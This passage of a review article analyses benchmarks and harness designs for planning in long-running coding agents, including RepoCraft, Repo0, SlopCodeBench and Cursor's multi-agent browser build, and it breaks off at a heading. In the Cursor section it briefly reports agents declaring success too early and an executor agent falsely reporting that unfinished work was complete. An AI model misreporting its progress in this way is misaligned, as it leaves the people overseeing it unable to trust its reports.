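Luo and colleagues tested ZeroRepo on RepoCraft, their own benchmark, which asks for replicas of six well-known Python projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), pandas (data tables), sympy (symbolic mathematics), statsmodels (statistics), requests (web requests) and django (websites). The agent gets a description of each project under an invented name, such as MLKit-Py for scikit-learn. The new name probably does little to disguise the project, because ZeroRepo's features for MLKit-Py include NuSVR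 and HistGradientBoosting, which are scikit-learn's own names. Some of what looks like planning may therefore be the model's memory of scikit-learn.

The benchmark has 1,052 tasks, each based on the original developers' tests for one algorithm. A grading agent looks for the algorithm in the generated code, and a model votes on whether the code it found is a match. The voting rate is the share of tasks with a match. The agent then rewrites the developers' test to use the names in the generated code and runs it. The pass rate is the share of tasks whose test passes.

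Coverage, a separate measure, is the share of categories in the project's official documentation that match at least one generated feature. The grader takes the features from the plan if the system produces a structured one, and from the code otherwise. A planned feature could therefore count towards coverage even if its code did nothing, so the pass rate is the better guide.

The comparison dates from September 2025. All figures except lines of code are percentages.

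| System | Model | Coverage | Voting rate | Pass rate | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo | Qwen3-Coder | 75.1 | 68.0 | 57.3 | 36,941 |
| Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.2 | 52.5 | 33.9 | 10,587 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.0 | 37.9 | 14.5 | 1,485 |
| Codex CLI | o3 pro | 28.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 612 |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 458 |
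| OpenHands | o3-mini | 22.0 | 16.9 | 5.1 | 292 |
| Original projects | – | – | 92.0 | 81.0 | 97,820 |

The original projects passed only 81.0% of tasks under this grader, so ZeroRepo's score was fairly close to the practical maximum. Human judges found a similar gap on a sample of 100 tasks, passing ZeroRepo on 62% and Claude Code on 33%.

### How much of the gap comes from the graph

ZeroRepo didn't win by using a better model. OpenHands ran on the same two models and passed about one task in twenty.

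The agents without a graph mostly stopped far too soon, though. Nobody can write a statistics library in 292 lines. Luo and colleagues gave each terminal agent up to 30 rounds, and after the first round a standard prompt asked whether anything was missing or could be improved. The agent could end the job by replying "yes" to say that it had finished. Codex added no new features after four or five rounds. ZeroRepo has to work through every function in its graph, and with o3-mini an average project had 240 classes and 637 functions, each with its own tests and debugging. Thirty rounds of general prompting is not an equal budget. A plain list of features and a rule against stopping early might have closed much of the gap, but the study has no such arm. (Agents that build too little are also a problem in multi-hour application builds.)

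Code length doesn't fully explain the difference in pass rates. On django, Claude Code wrote more code than ZeroRepo with o3-mini (34,302 lines compared with 27,647) but passed 33.9% of tasks, while ZeroRepo passed 74.1%. Claude Code's repository had a matching algorithm for 66.1% of tasks, so only about half of its matches worked, compared with 88% of ZeroRepo's.

The same calculation over all six projects roughly splits the 36-point gap. About 65% of Claude Code's matching algorithms passed, compared with about 93% of ZeroRepo's. If Claude Code had matched as many algorithms as ZeroRepo and still got 65% of them right, it would have passed about 48% of tasks. Missing algorithms therefore account for about 15 points of the gap, and faulty ones for the other 21. Those 21 points could come from the graph, which fixes how the parts fit together, or from ZeroRepo's compulsory tests.

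The paper's ablations don't settle this, because it gives no pass rate for either. In one, ZeroRepo planned scikit-learn without the feature catalogue. Its coverage after 30 rounds was 87.2%, compared with 95.7% with the catalogue, but it reached 97.9% after ten more rounds, so the catalogue mainly saves time. The version without the catalogue also differs from Claude Code, which covered 59.6%, in its model, testing and stopping rule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the graph's structure, although Luo and colleagues say it does.

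The other ablation stopped the agent from using the graph to search for code while it was coding. The number of steps needed to find the right code rose from 6.2 to 13.3 for integration tests and from 5.8 to 8.5 for debugging. The graph helped the agent find code in its own project, but the step counts don't show whether the finished code worked better.

### Repo0 and an architecture that changes before coding

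Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the plan's effect in *Repo0*. They compared systems on the same two models, and after each system designed its repository, the same program wrote, tested and repaired the code. Two engineers also removed hints about structure from RepoCraft's descriptions. The system without a planning graph was mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with no design stage, and the paper doesn't explain how it fits into this setup.

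Their own system, Repo0, keeps one graph of requirements and another of components, and records which components serve which requirements. It treats the first architecture as a draft and revises the components using two measures. One is cohesion, which measures whether the requirements served by a component belong together. It is the number of links among those requirements divided by the number possible, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* requirements. A component with four requirements and two links has a cohesion of 2/6, or 0.33. Repo0 splits a component when its cohesion is below 0.67 and it serves enough requirements to be worth dividing.

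To check whether two components do the same job, Repo0 computes their coupling, which is the number of requirements they share divided by the number that at least one of them serves. If coupling exceeds 0.7 and the requirements are linked, a model decides whether to merge the components. Repo0 repeats this until there is nothing left to split or merge.

Repo0 does all of its splitting and merging before coding starts, and the architecture is then fixed. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call this continuous evolution and argue that a good structure emerges during coding. Failed tests can lead Repo0 to rewrite a component's description or interface, but not to change the boundaries between components. The experiment therefore compares a revised upfront plan with a first draft, and doesn't test replanning based on execution feedback.

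The table shows pass rates in percent for the three projects reported in the paper.

| Model and project | mini-SWE-agent | Repository Planning Graph | Repo0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, requests | 4.1 | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, statsmodels | 0.0 | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, django | 37.0 | 47.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, requests | 21.9 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, statsmodels | 2.7 | 39.3 | 69.0 |
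| DeepSeek V3.2, django | 10.7 | 46.5 | 74.1 |

Both graph-based systems beat the loop every time, usually by a wide margin. But the zero on statsmodels is odd, because the grader found a matching algorithm for 31.9% of tasks and none passed. A shared fault, such as a package that won't import, seems more likely than dozens of separate mistakes, and an agent could find such a fault by running the code.

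The systems may also have been tested on different tasks. On requests, every baseline's pass rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 73. Repo0's 50.98% with GPT-5 mini does not, even as an average of three runs, but it does match 26 out of 51. The DeepSeek scores for requests and django are safer to compare, because all three systems' scores fit the same totals (73 tasks for requests and 243 for django). On those, the planning graph still beat the loop by 36 to 40 points.

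A planning graph isn't always better than a simpler plan. Paper2Code, which plans, analyses and codes in fixed stages, passed 49.6% of the statsmodels tasks with DeepSeek V3.2, more than the graph did. Its coverage of that project was only 14.8%, another sign that coverage is a poor guide to whether the code works.

### Dependency order and revision in Repo0

In tests with GPT-5 mini, Chen and colleagues then removed parts of Repo0 one at a time. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points.

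| Part removed | requests | statsmodels | django |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the first architecture | −8.5 | −12.0 | −13.3 |
| Dependency order when writing code | 0.0 | −30.0 | −6.7 |
| Related requirements in the prompt | −5.6 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Separate graphs for requirements and components | −2.3 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

Dependency order had the largest effect on statsmodels, where the pass rate fell from 85.5% to 55.5% without it, while coverage stayed at 80.7%. The agent apparently still wrote the same range of features, but more of them failed. When an agent writes a component before its dependencies, it has to guess what those dependencies will look like, and a wrong guess leaves code that doesn't fit together.

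This is some of the best evidence that a plan can help an agent that already gets feedback, because both versions ran tests and repaired their code, and the repairs did not make up for the wrong order. It is weaker evidence that writing the order down helps, because the ablation did not test an agent that chose its own order. An ordinary agent would probably write the shared base classes before the models that use them without being told to.

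Size alone doesn't predict the effect. Order made no difference for requests, whose original has only 17 source files. But django lost far less than statsmodels, even though the original django has 681 files to statsmodels's 271. In the CodeMeepo translations, coordination mattered most when modules depended closely on one another. That may explain the differences here too, but three projects are too few to be sure.

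Revising the architecture helped on all three projects, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Without revision, the pass rate on statsmodels is 73.5% in the ablation table but 81.9% in a later comparison in the same paper, also with GPT-5 mini. Removing revision therefore lowers the pass rate by either 12.0 or 3.6 points. Many of the changes on the two larger projects are also suspiciously round (30.00, 12.00, 10.00) for averages of three runs over many tasks.

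When a model chose what to revise without the two measures, results on statsmodels got worse after the first round of revision. The model tended to keep dividing components that were already small enough.

With DeepSeek V3.2, generating statsmodels cost $28 using Repo0 and about $64 using the Repository Planning Graph, although Repo0 cost about $9 more on django. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to fewer repairs of overlapping or conflicting code.

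### Rebuilding scikit-learn with parts of the plan withheld

In both systems the model has to invent the structure, and it may invent a poor one. *Closing the Loop* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a tool, RPG-Encoder, to extract a planning graph from a finished project. ZeroRepo then rebuilt the project from the graph alone. This is close to giving the agent a plan known to be correct, which none of the bug-fixing experiments did.

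Another version of ZeroRepo worked from the project's official documentation and made its own plan as it went. Across all six RepoCraft projects, GPT-5 mini passed 86.0% of tasks with the extracted graph and 52.6% with the documentation.

The researchers then withheld parts of the graph while GPT-5 mini rebuilt scikit-learn. They first removed the details of individual functions and the links between them, so the agent had to work out the inputs, outputs and order on its own. Next they removed the files and folders too, leaving only descriptions of what the library should do.

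| What the agent received | Coverage (%) | Pass rate (%) | Files | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 100.0 | 82.8 | 256 | 96,831 |
| No function-level structure | 91.5 | 74.1 | 248 | 87,413 |
| No function-level or file-level structure | 87.2 | 65.3 | 157 | 63,489 |
| Documentation only | 72.3 | 55.6 | 76 | 12,007 |

Each level of structure added about nine points. Without the file layout, the agent put more features into fewer files, and more of its code failed. Comparing these levels isolates the effect of structure better than the comparison with Claude Code does, because the model and most of the system stay the same.

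The remaining ten-point difference, between the bare descriptions and the documentation, is harder to interpret because the agent stopped when it judged the work complete with the documentation, but continued until it had processed every item with a graph. It wrote five times as much code from the bare descriptions as from the documentation, for a fairly modest gain. Stopping early lowers the score, but apparently by much less than the difference in code length would suggest.

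Structure added 17.5 points in total, which is probably close to the most a structural plan could add here. The graph came from the real scikit-learn, so its layout was already known to work, and its real file and function names may have helped the model reproduce the original code from memory. An agent that starts from a description has neither advantage. The result also comes from a single project.

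### Current agents without a planning graph

The loops that did badly in 2025 ran on models that are now well out of date. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests agents on building web applications from scratch. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, at an average of $22 and 41 minutes per application. It ran in OpenHands, the harness that passed about 5% of RepoCraft's tasks with o3-mini. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol scored between 79% and 81% in the same harness. Building a web application is a different kind of task from building a copy of pandas, so these scores can't replace RepoCraft results. But they show that an agent can now build a working application without a special planning system.

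Agents can also work for much longer. The research group Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, without seeing the original code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though it cautions that the program may have been in the model's training data.

Results on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests whether agents can build a complete repository from a written description, are less clear. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45.1 for GPT-5.5. But Chen and colleagues point out that the benchmark's instructions include the correct architecture, so the agents start with much of the plan already made.

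*ProgramBench* (2026) gives agents only a compiled program and its documentation, and they have to design and write the source code themselves. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent loop, fully reproduced only one of the 200 programs, although it passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of them. Newer models may do much better.

The gap that Luo and colleagues measured in 2025 has probably narrowed. Much of it arose because agents stopped after a few hundred or a few thousand lines, and current agents can write far more. No one seems to have published a test of a current frontier model on RepoCraft with and without a graph, so how much of the gap remains is unknown. Chen and colleagues still found a large gap in 2026, but they used GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, which are well behind the frontier.

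A newer benchmark, *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), could help test the effect of planning. It gives commercial coding agents a requirements document and an empty workspace, and counts a project as solved only if every hidden test passes. Its 17 projects cover six languages, so it would also show whether the results extend beyond Python. Because it supplies the interfaces, though, it would miss any benefit from designing them well.

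## Requirements that arrive in stages

In the repository tasks, the agent had its whole specification at the start. Real users often ask for more once they have tried the program, and the agent then has to extend code it wrote without knowing what would come next. A plan for the first version helps with the second only if it leaves room for requests nobody has made yet. Execution feedback doesn't help much with this, because tests of the current version cover only what the user has asked for so far, and code that passes all of them may still be very hard to extend.

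### Extending a code search tool

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. In one task, the agent first writes a command-line tool that searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions. Four later requests add, in order, JavaScript and C++, patterns that match the structure of code, new kinds of rules and automatic fixes, and support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes the .py extension in its main loop can pass every test at the first stage but has to restructure the loop at the second.

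All seven set-ups compared on this task passed every test at the first two stages. At the third, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Spark passed 23 and failed all six tests of the main feature. Orlanski and colleagues attribute the difference to early design, because some agents had made it easy to add new kinds of rules and others had hard-coded the first ones. But the third stage is also harder to program. Giving the weaker models a well-designed second version to extend would have shown how much the design mattered.

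The benchmark's first edition had 20 problems divided into 93 stages, called checkpoints, and the current one has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of its previous session. A plan made at the first checkpoint therefore survives only in the structure of the code, or in a file if the agent saved it to one. The agent never sees the tests or the later specifications.

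The benchmark has three levels of correctness. A checkpoint is core correct if the program passes the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. It is correct in isolation if the program passes all the new tests, including hidden edge cases, and strictly correct if it also passes every test from earlier checkpoints. One unrepaired bug at the second checkpoint therefore makes all the later ones fail the strict measure. In the first edition, no agent completed a whole problem. Opus 4.6 had the best strict score, 17.2%, with 21.5% correct in isolation and 53.8% core correct.

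### Measuring structural decay

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decay that tests don't detect. One is erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every branch and loop. Its mass is that complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

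Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 (16 × 10), and the ten small ones together also have 160 (10 × 4 × 4), so erosion is 0.5.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

In the first edition, erosion rose during 80% of runs and verbosity rose during 89.8%. In one circuit-simulation problem with eight checkpoints, Opus 4.6's main function grew from 84 lines with complexity 29 to 1,099 lines with complexity 285. Nine commands each had their own copy of much the same argument-parsing code.

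Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.31 in 48 maintained open-source projects. This is only a rough comparison, because the projects differ from the agents' programs in age, purpose and how they were built. The projects also decayed more slowly, but rates of decay are even harder to compare, because an agent's program gains a set of features at each checkpoint, while a mature project may change little between two sampled commits.

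### The plan-first prompt

Orlanski and colleagues tried three prompts. The baseline told the agent to solve the specification and do nothing else. The quality-focused prompt warned against oversized functions, needless checks, deep nesting and other bad habits. The plan-first prompt began its list of steps with "Before coding plan out what you need to implement."

That prompt also told the agent to write a simple solution, check it and refactor it, and it repeated most of the quality-focused prompt's style rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate planning. The prompt didn't ask the agent to think about what users might want later, and its instruction to write the simple solution first may have discouraged that.

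The table shows the percentage of the 196 checkpoints that each model got right in the current edition.

| Model | Core, baseline | Core, quality-focused | Core, plan-first | Isolation, baseline | Isolation, quality-focused | Isolation, plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 | 26.0 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

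With the plan-first prompt, each model had one to three more core-correct checkpoints. On the stricter measure, GPT-5.3 Codex passed nine fewer checkpoints, GPT-5.5 passed eight fewer and GPT-5.4 passed three more. A plan drawn from the specification might cover the stated behaviour well but miss unstated cases. However, each prompt was run only once, so these differences could be chance.

The effect on code quality is clearer. In the first edition, which compared the prompts on GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, both longer prompts lowered erosion and verbosity at the first checkpoint. The quality-focused prompt cut initial verbosity by about a third on each model. After that, the code got worse at about the same rate as with the baseline prompt, with no significant differences in rate, and most of the initial improvement remained at the end. The shared style rules are a more likely cause of the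 cleaner start than the planning step. An experiment could check this by keeping the rules and the refactoring in both arms and removing only the plan from one.

In the current edition, the plan-first prompt raised the cost per checkpoint from $0.72 to $0.83 with GPT-5.4 and from $1.51 to $1.61 with GPT-5.5. The quality-focused prompt cost slightly more, at $0.90 and $1.68.

### Whether decay makes later work harder

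The case for planning a clean structure depends on messy code causing failures later, and the evidence for that is weak so far. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, erosion at one checkpoint had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with its cost. Eroded code may therefore be a little more expensive to extend.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the agent had written for the earlier changes. Across 1,996 such pairs of runs, from five coding systems and two models, the completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own code.

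Most of the trouble came from bugs left over from earlier tasks. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed hidden tests from an earlier task, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting text into lines, then reused it in the next task, which it also failed.

In 619 pairs, the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. Agents then completed the next task 57.0% of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers' code, a difference that could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1 points). The typical change was 17 lines long and followed at most two earlier agent changes, so bad structure might still make later work harder over a longer history. But on projects like these, a plan would help later work mainly by preventing mistakes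 in what the program does, and less by making the code tidier.

Feedback during the work can also control decay better than the upfront prompts did. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the functions an agent had changed and sent it a list of those with complexity above 6 after every turn that changed code. A control group got the same instructions equally often, but without the measurements.

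| Model, 35 SlopCodeBench problems | Final erosion, reminders only | Change with complexity reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |

Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so the decay did stop here. Part of the improvement is superficial, because an agent can lower erosion just by splitting up a function. Splitting the 100-line function in the earlier example into four equal parts would reduce erosion from 0.5 to zero. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18% of the difference remained for the three models with high erosion. But total branching in those models' programs fell by 14 to 21%, so the code did become somewhat simpler.

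The programs did not become more correct. With reports on both complexity and untested lines, the share of hidden tests passed changed by −1.7 points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). Pass rates on SlopCodeBench are now close to saturation, which could hide a benefit.

### How much a planner could foresee

A planner can prepare for a later request only if earlier requests give some sign of it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 groups of later requirements in 61 tasks. Only 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported, and for 16 of these the agent had enough detail to build the feature early at little risk. Another 85 depended on information that the user had not yet given or on something discovered later. A good design can make unforeseen changes easier, but on tasks like these an agent could rarely have planned the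 specific changes in advance.

Feng and colleagues also ran each task three ways with the same final requirements. On average, twelve models completed 40.3% of tasks when they got all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of failures. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, scored 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1% in the same three conditions.

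Agents that got all the requirements at once had a single session, while the others got another turn with each new request. Each new request also left out anything that already worked, which gave the agent a hint about what was missing. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that knowing the requirements in advance is harmful. A fairer comparison would give one group the full specification at the start and as many turns as the other group.

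### Ordering known requirements

*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies staged work in which the agent sees every requirement at the start and must choose the order. Its 112 tasks come from 29 sequences of merged changes in open-source projects, 57 university programming projects and 26 lines of research in which papers built on earlier code. Each task has smaller units with their own tests, more than 5,300 in all.

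For each task, Li and colleagues built a graph of prerequisites from the source material. They linked two units if their reference changes overlapped in the same file, or if the later one imported, called or extended something the earlier one created. They ignored generated files and files that most changes touch, because these would have linked nearly all the units. The graph misses dependencies that run through settings or data formats, so a plan can lose marks for listing a real prerequisite.

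In one set of runs, the agent had to write a plan before changing any code. The plan had to list every requirement and its prerequisites. The planning score in the table is the F1 score for those prerequisite links. The regression rate is how often previously passing tests later failed. The last column comes from runs with GPT-5.4 in every harness.

| Harness | Planning score | Tests written per task | Regression rate (%) | Tasks resolved with GPT-5.4 (%) |
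|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.71 | 28 | 7.11 | 12.5 |
| Codex | 0.67 | 24 | 4.83 | 13.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.58 | 22 | 6.91 | 10.7 |
| OpenHands | 0.39 | 16 | 2.46 | 6.3 |
| SWE-agent | 0.37 | 15 | 2.18 | 5.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.27 | 11 | 0.24 | 4.5 |

The harnesses with better plans generally resolved more tasks, but this is a correlation, since no experiment added or removed a plan. Li and colleagues made the plan optional in ordinary runs and compulsory in the planning runs, but they don't compare success under the two instructions. The six harnesses rank in the same order by number of tests written as by planning score, so testing could explain the pattern just as well. The Repo0 ablation is better evidence that order matters, because ignoring dependency order lowered the pass rate by up to 30 points.

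It is also uncertain how much foresight the planning score measures. The files given to the agent list each unit's prerequisites, so an agent could apparently have copied many of the links from them. A low score may partly reflect careless reading.

The low regression rates at the bottom of the table are also misleading, because an agent that passes few tests has few it can later break.

Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code achieved the best result on the benchmark, 25.0%, when the researchers restarted the agent on unfinished work. Most of the solved tasks came from university projects, which tend to have short chains of prerequisites. With GPT-5.4 and no restarts, none of the six harnesses solved any of the 29 tasks drawn from open-source project histories.

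## Multi-hour application builds and projects with many agents

Unlike a LOOPSBENCH task, a request for a new application may be a single sentence, so the agent has to decide on the requirements before it can put them in order. When hundreds of agents build one program, they also need a way to avoid duplicating each other's work. An upfront plan could help with both problems. Most of the evidence comes from engineers at Anthropic and at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describing systems they built. They report few runs and often changed several parts of a system at once.

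### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a harness with three agents. One of them, the planner, expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical choices, because one wrong detail could cause errors in everything built on it.

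The generator writes the application in sprints, one feature at a time. After each sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, then grades its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator also agree on a contract describing what the generator will build and how the evaluator will test it. The harness plans the overall scope at the start and the details of each sprint just before writing its code. Later contracts can therefore draw on what happened in earlier sprints, which hadn't yet run when the original specification was written.

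Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. Both got the same prompt, to build a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor and a playable test mode. Rajasekaran reported that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code linking the characters to the game was broken. In the harness run, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, including animation, sound and an AI-assisted level designer. Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, though it had rough physics and a wall too high to jump over.

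The extra features came from the planner, but the evaluator probably did more to make the game work. The contract for the third sprint alone listed 27 things to test, and the evaluator found faults such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag. The single agent might have found the fault in its own version by starting a game and pressing a key.

The harness also spent 22 times as much money as the single agent. Rajasekaran described one pair of runs and judged the results personally. A fairer comparison would give the single agent $200 and tell it to keep testing. Another would give it the planner's specification but no evaluator.

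### Parts removed as the models improved

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing them one at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work.

| Part | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Restart the agent with an empty context and a handoff note, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early near its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
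| Sprints | Keep the generator on one feature at a time | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after each sprint | Find faults before the next feature | Moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Turn a short prompt into a specification | Kept |

Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator built an application with fewer features. Given only the prompt, the generator started coding without first writing a specification. Rajasekaran does not report feature counts or the number of runs.

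So Opus 4.6 no longer needed help dividing the work into steps, but it still needed help deciding how much to build. Execution feedback couldn't show which features were missing, as on RepoCraft, where the agents without a graph also stopped too soon.

This doesn't show that the planner has to be a separate agent. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious and look for places to add AI features, while the generator without a planner had only the raw prompt. Telling the generator to write an ambitious specification first might have worked as well. More features also aren't always an improvement, since the user who asked for a game maker hadn't asked for music or shareable links.

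Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness by asking it to build a browser-based music production program. The table combines the three rounds of building and three rounds of evaluation.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| Building | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
| Evaluation | 25 minutes | $10.39 |

Planning itself took less than half a percent of the budget, but it also raised later costs because the generator had to build everything in the specification.

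The plan also didn't ensure that the generator finished the work. After the first round, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, though the specification called for such features. After the second round, the record button still didn't capture sound. The extra building prompted by these two reports cost $42.77.

The planner and evaluator therefore seem to depend on each other. The specification gave the evaluator a list of features to check, and the evaluator made the generator build more of them. Without an evaluator, a long specification might have led the generator to add more buttons that did nothing. Removing either part alone can't show how much each contributes when they work together.

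With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found the evaluator worth its cost only on work near the limit of what the model could do alone. There is no similar account of when the planner stops being worthwhile.

### Cursor's agents without a leader

Cursor's experiments began with one agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, describes asking Opus 4.5 for a long, detailed plan for a web browser engine, then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent lost track of its work and kept declaring success far too early. Lin next had an agent map the major pieces of work and their dependencies, and started separate agents on them by hand. These agents got more done, but the results were little better, because the agents couldn't tell each other what they had learned.

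Cursor then tried many agents with no leader, as Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). The team expected planning ahead to be too rigid for a large project. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that an update would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the project.

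The queue for the lock is weak evidence for planning, since better software can fix it. It is more relevant that the agents avoided hard tasks, because an agent choosing its own next task can always find an easy one. Someone may therefore have to assign the hard ones.

### A fixed plan, no separate planner, and many planners

Cursor then tried three ways of giving the agents direction.

| Design | Who planned | What happened |
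|---|---|---|
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner, before each cycle of work | Better coordination, but slow to respond to new problems |
| Executor and workers | The executor, throughout the run | Too few tasks, idle periods and false claims of completion |
| Recursive planners and workers | Several planners, throughout the run | About a week of work without intervention |

In the design with a fixed plan, the planner set out the approach and the deliverables. An executor took charge of the plan and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another cycle. This solved many of the coordination problems. But each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and when an agent discovered that the plan was wrong, others could keep following it until the next cycle.

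Cursor next removed the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went, without requiring a written plan. The system became more flexible at first. Then the executor began to pause at random, stop launching workers, write code itself and report that it had finished when it hadn't.

In the last design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and sends back a report with its changes, findings and concerns. The planner keeps replanning, using these reports to decide on further tasks. At its peak, this system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

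Removing the planner also changed the executor's job, so the comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect. The executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, edit, merge changes and decide when to stop. Lin attributes the executor's failure to having too many roles. The final design restored separate planners and also relieved them of coding, so either change could explain the improvement. Likewise, where hierarchical plans were enforced for single bugs, giving workers short assignments may have mattered more than the plan itself.

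Cursor arrived at these designs by reading logs and adjusting whatever seemed to be going wrong. Lin gives no scores for any of the three, and the models also changed during the project. The account shows how a fixed plan can fail, but not how much better the last design was.

### What the browser project produced

Cursor's main demonstration was a browser called FastRender. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code over about a week, with around 2,000 running at once at the peak.

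Two days after the announcement, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser didn't compile. An attempt to build it stopped with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Lin replied on Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that the build errors had since been fixed. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) followed the new instructions and got the browser to start. It displayed Google's home page and a blog legibly, though with some obvious glitches and with JavaScript still switched off.

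Lin later explained that Cursor had allowed errors on purpose. When every commit had to be correct, one small mistake could stop the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it. The team therefore accepted a low, steady error rate and suggested a repair pass before any release. With hundreds of agents changing the code at once, every commit could well contain an error under that policy.

Criticism of the design is more relevant to planning. In the same Hacker News discussion, a browser developer called polyglotfacto argued that the main rendering loop ignored the web standards and that the design could never support a real browser engine. Lin defended the work as a real attempt at complex systems. Lin later conceded that the architecture of a first, simpler version couldn't have grown into a full browser, and blamed the instructions for this.

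The instructions also didn't say whether the agents could use outside code. Cursor's chief executive had described the rendering engine as built from scratch, but another commenter, nindalf, pointed out that it used existing libraries for parsing web pages and running JavaScript. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen these libraries themselves because nobody had specified which parts they had to write. The instructions for a later run corrected this by listing the forbidden libraries. The planners could divide up the request but didn't supply the missing requirement.

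The critic embedding-shapes then built a much smaller browser with one Codex agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust libraries and displayed most of a blog correctly. A basic browser evidently doesn't need thousands of agents, though FastRender attempted more. A person directed the single agent throughout, so its work wasn't unplanned.

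### Dividing work with tests

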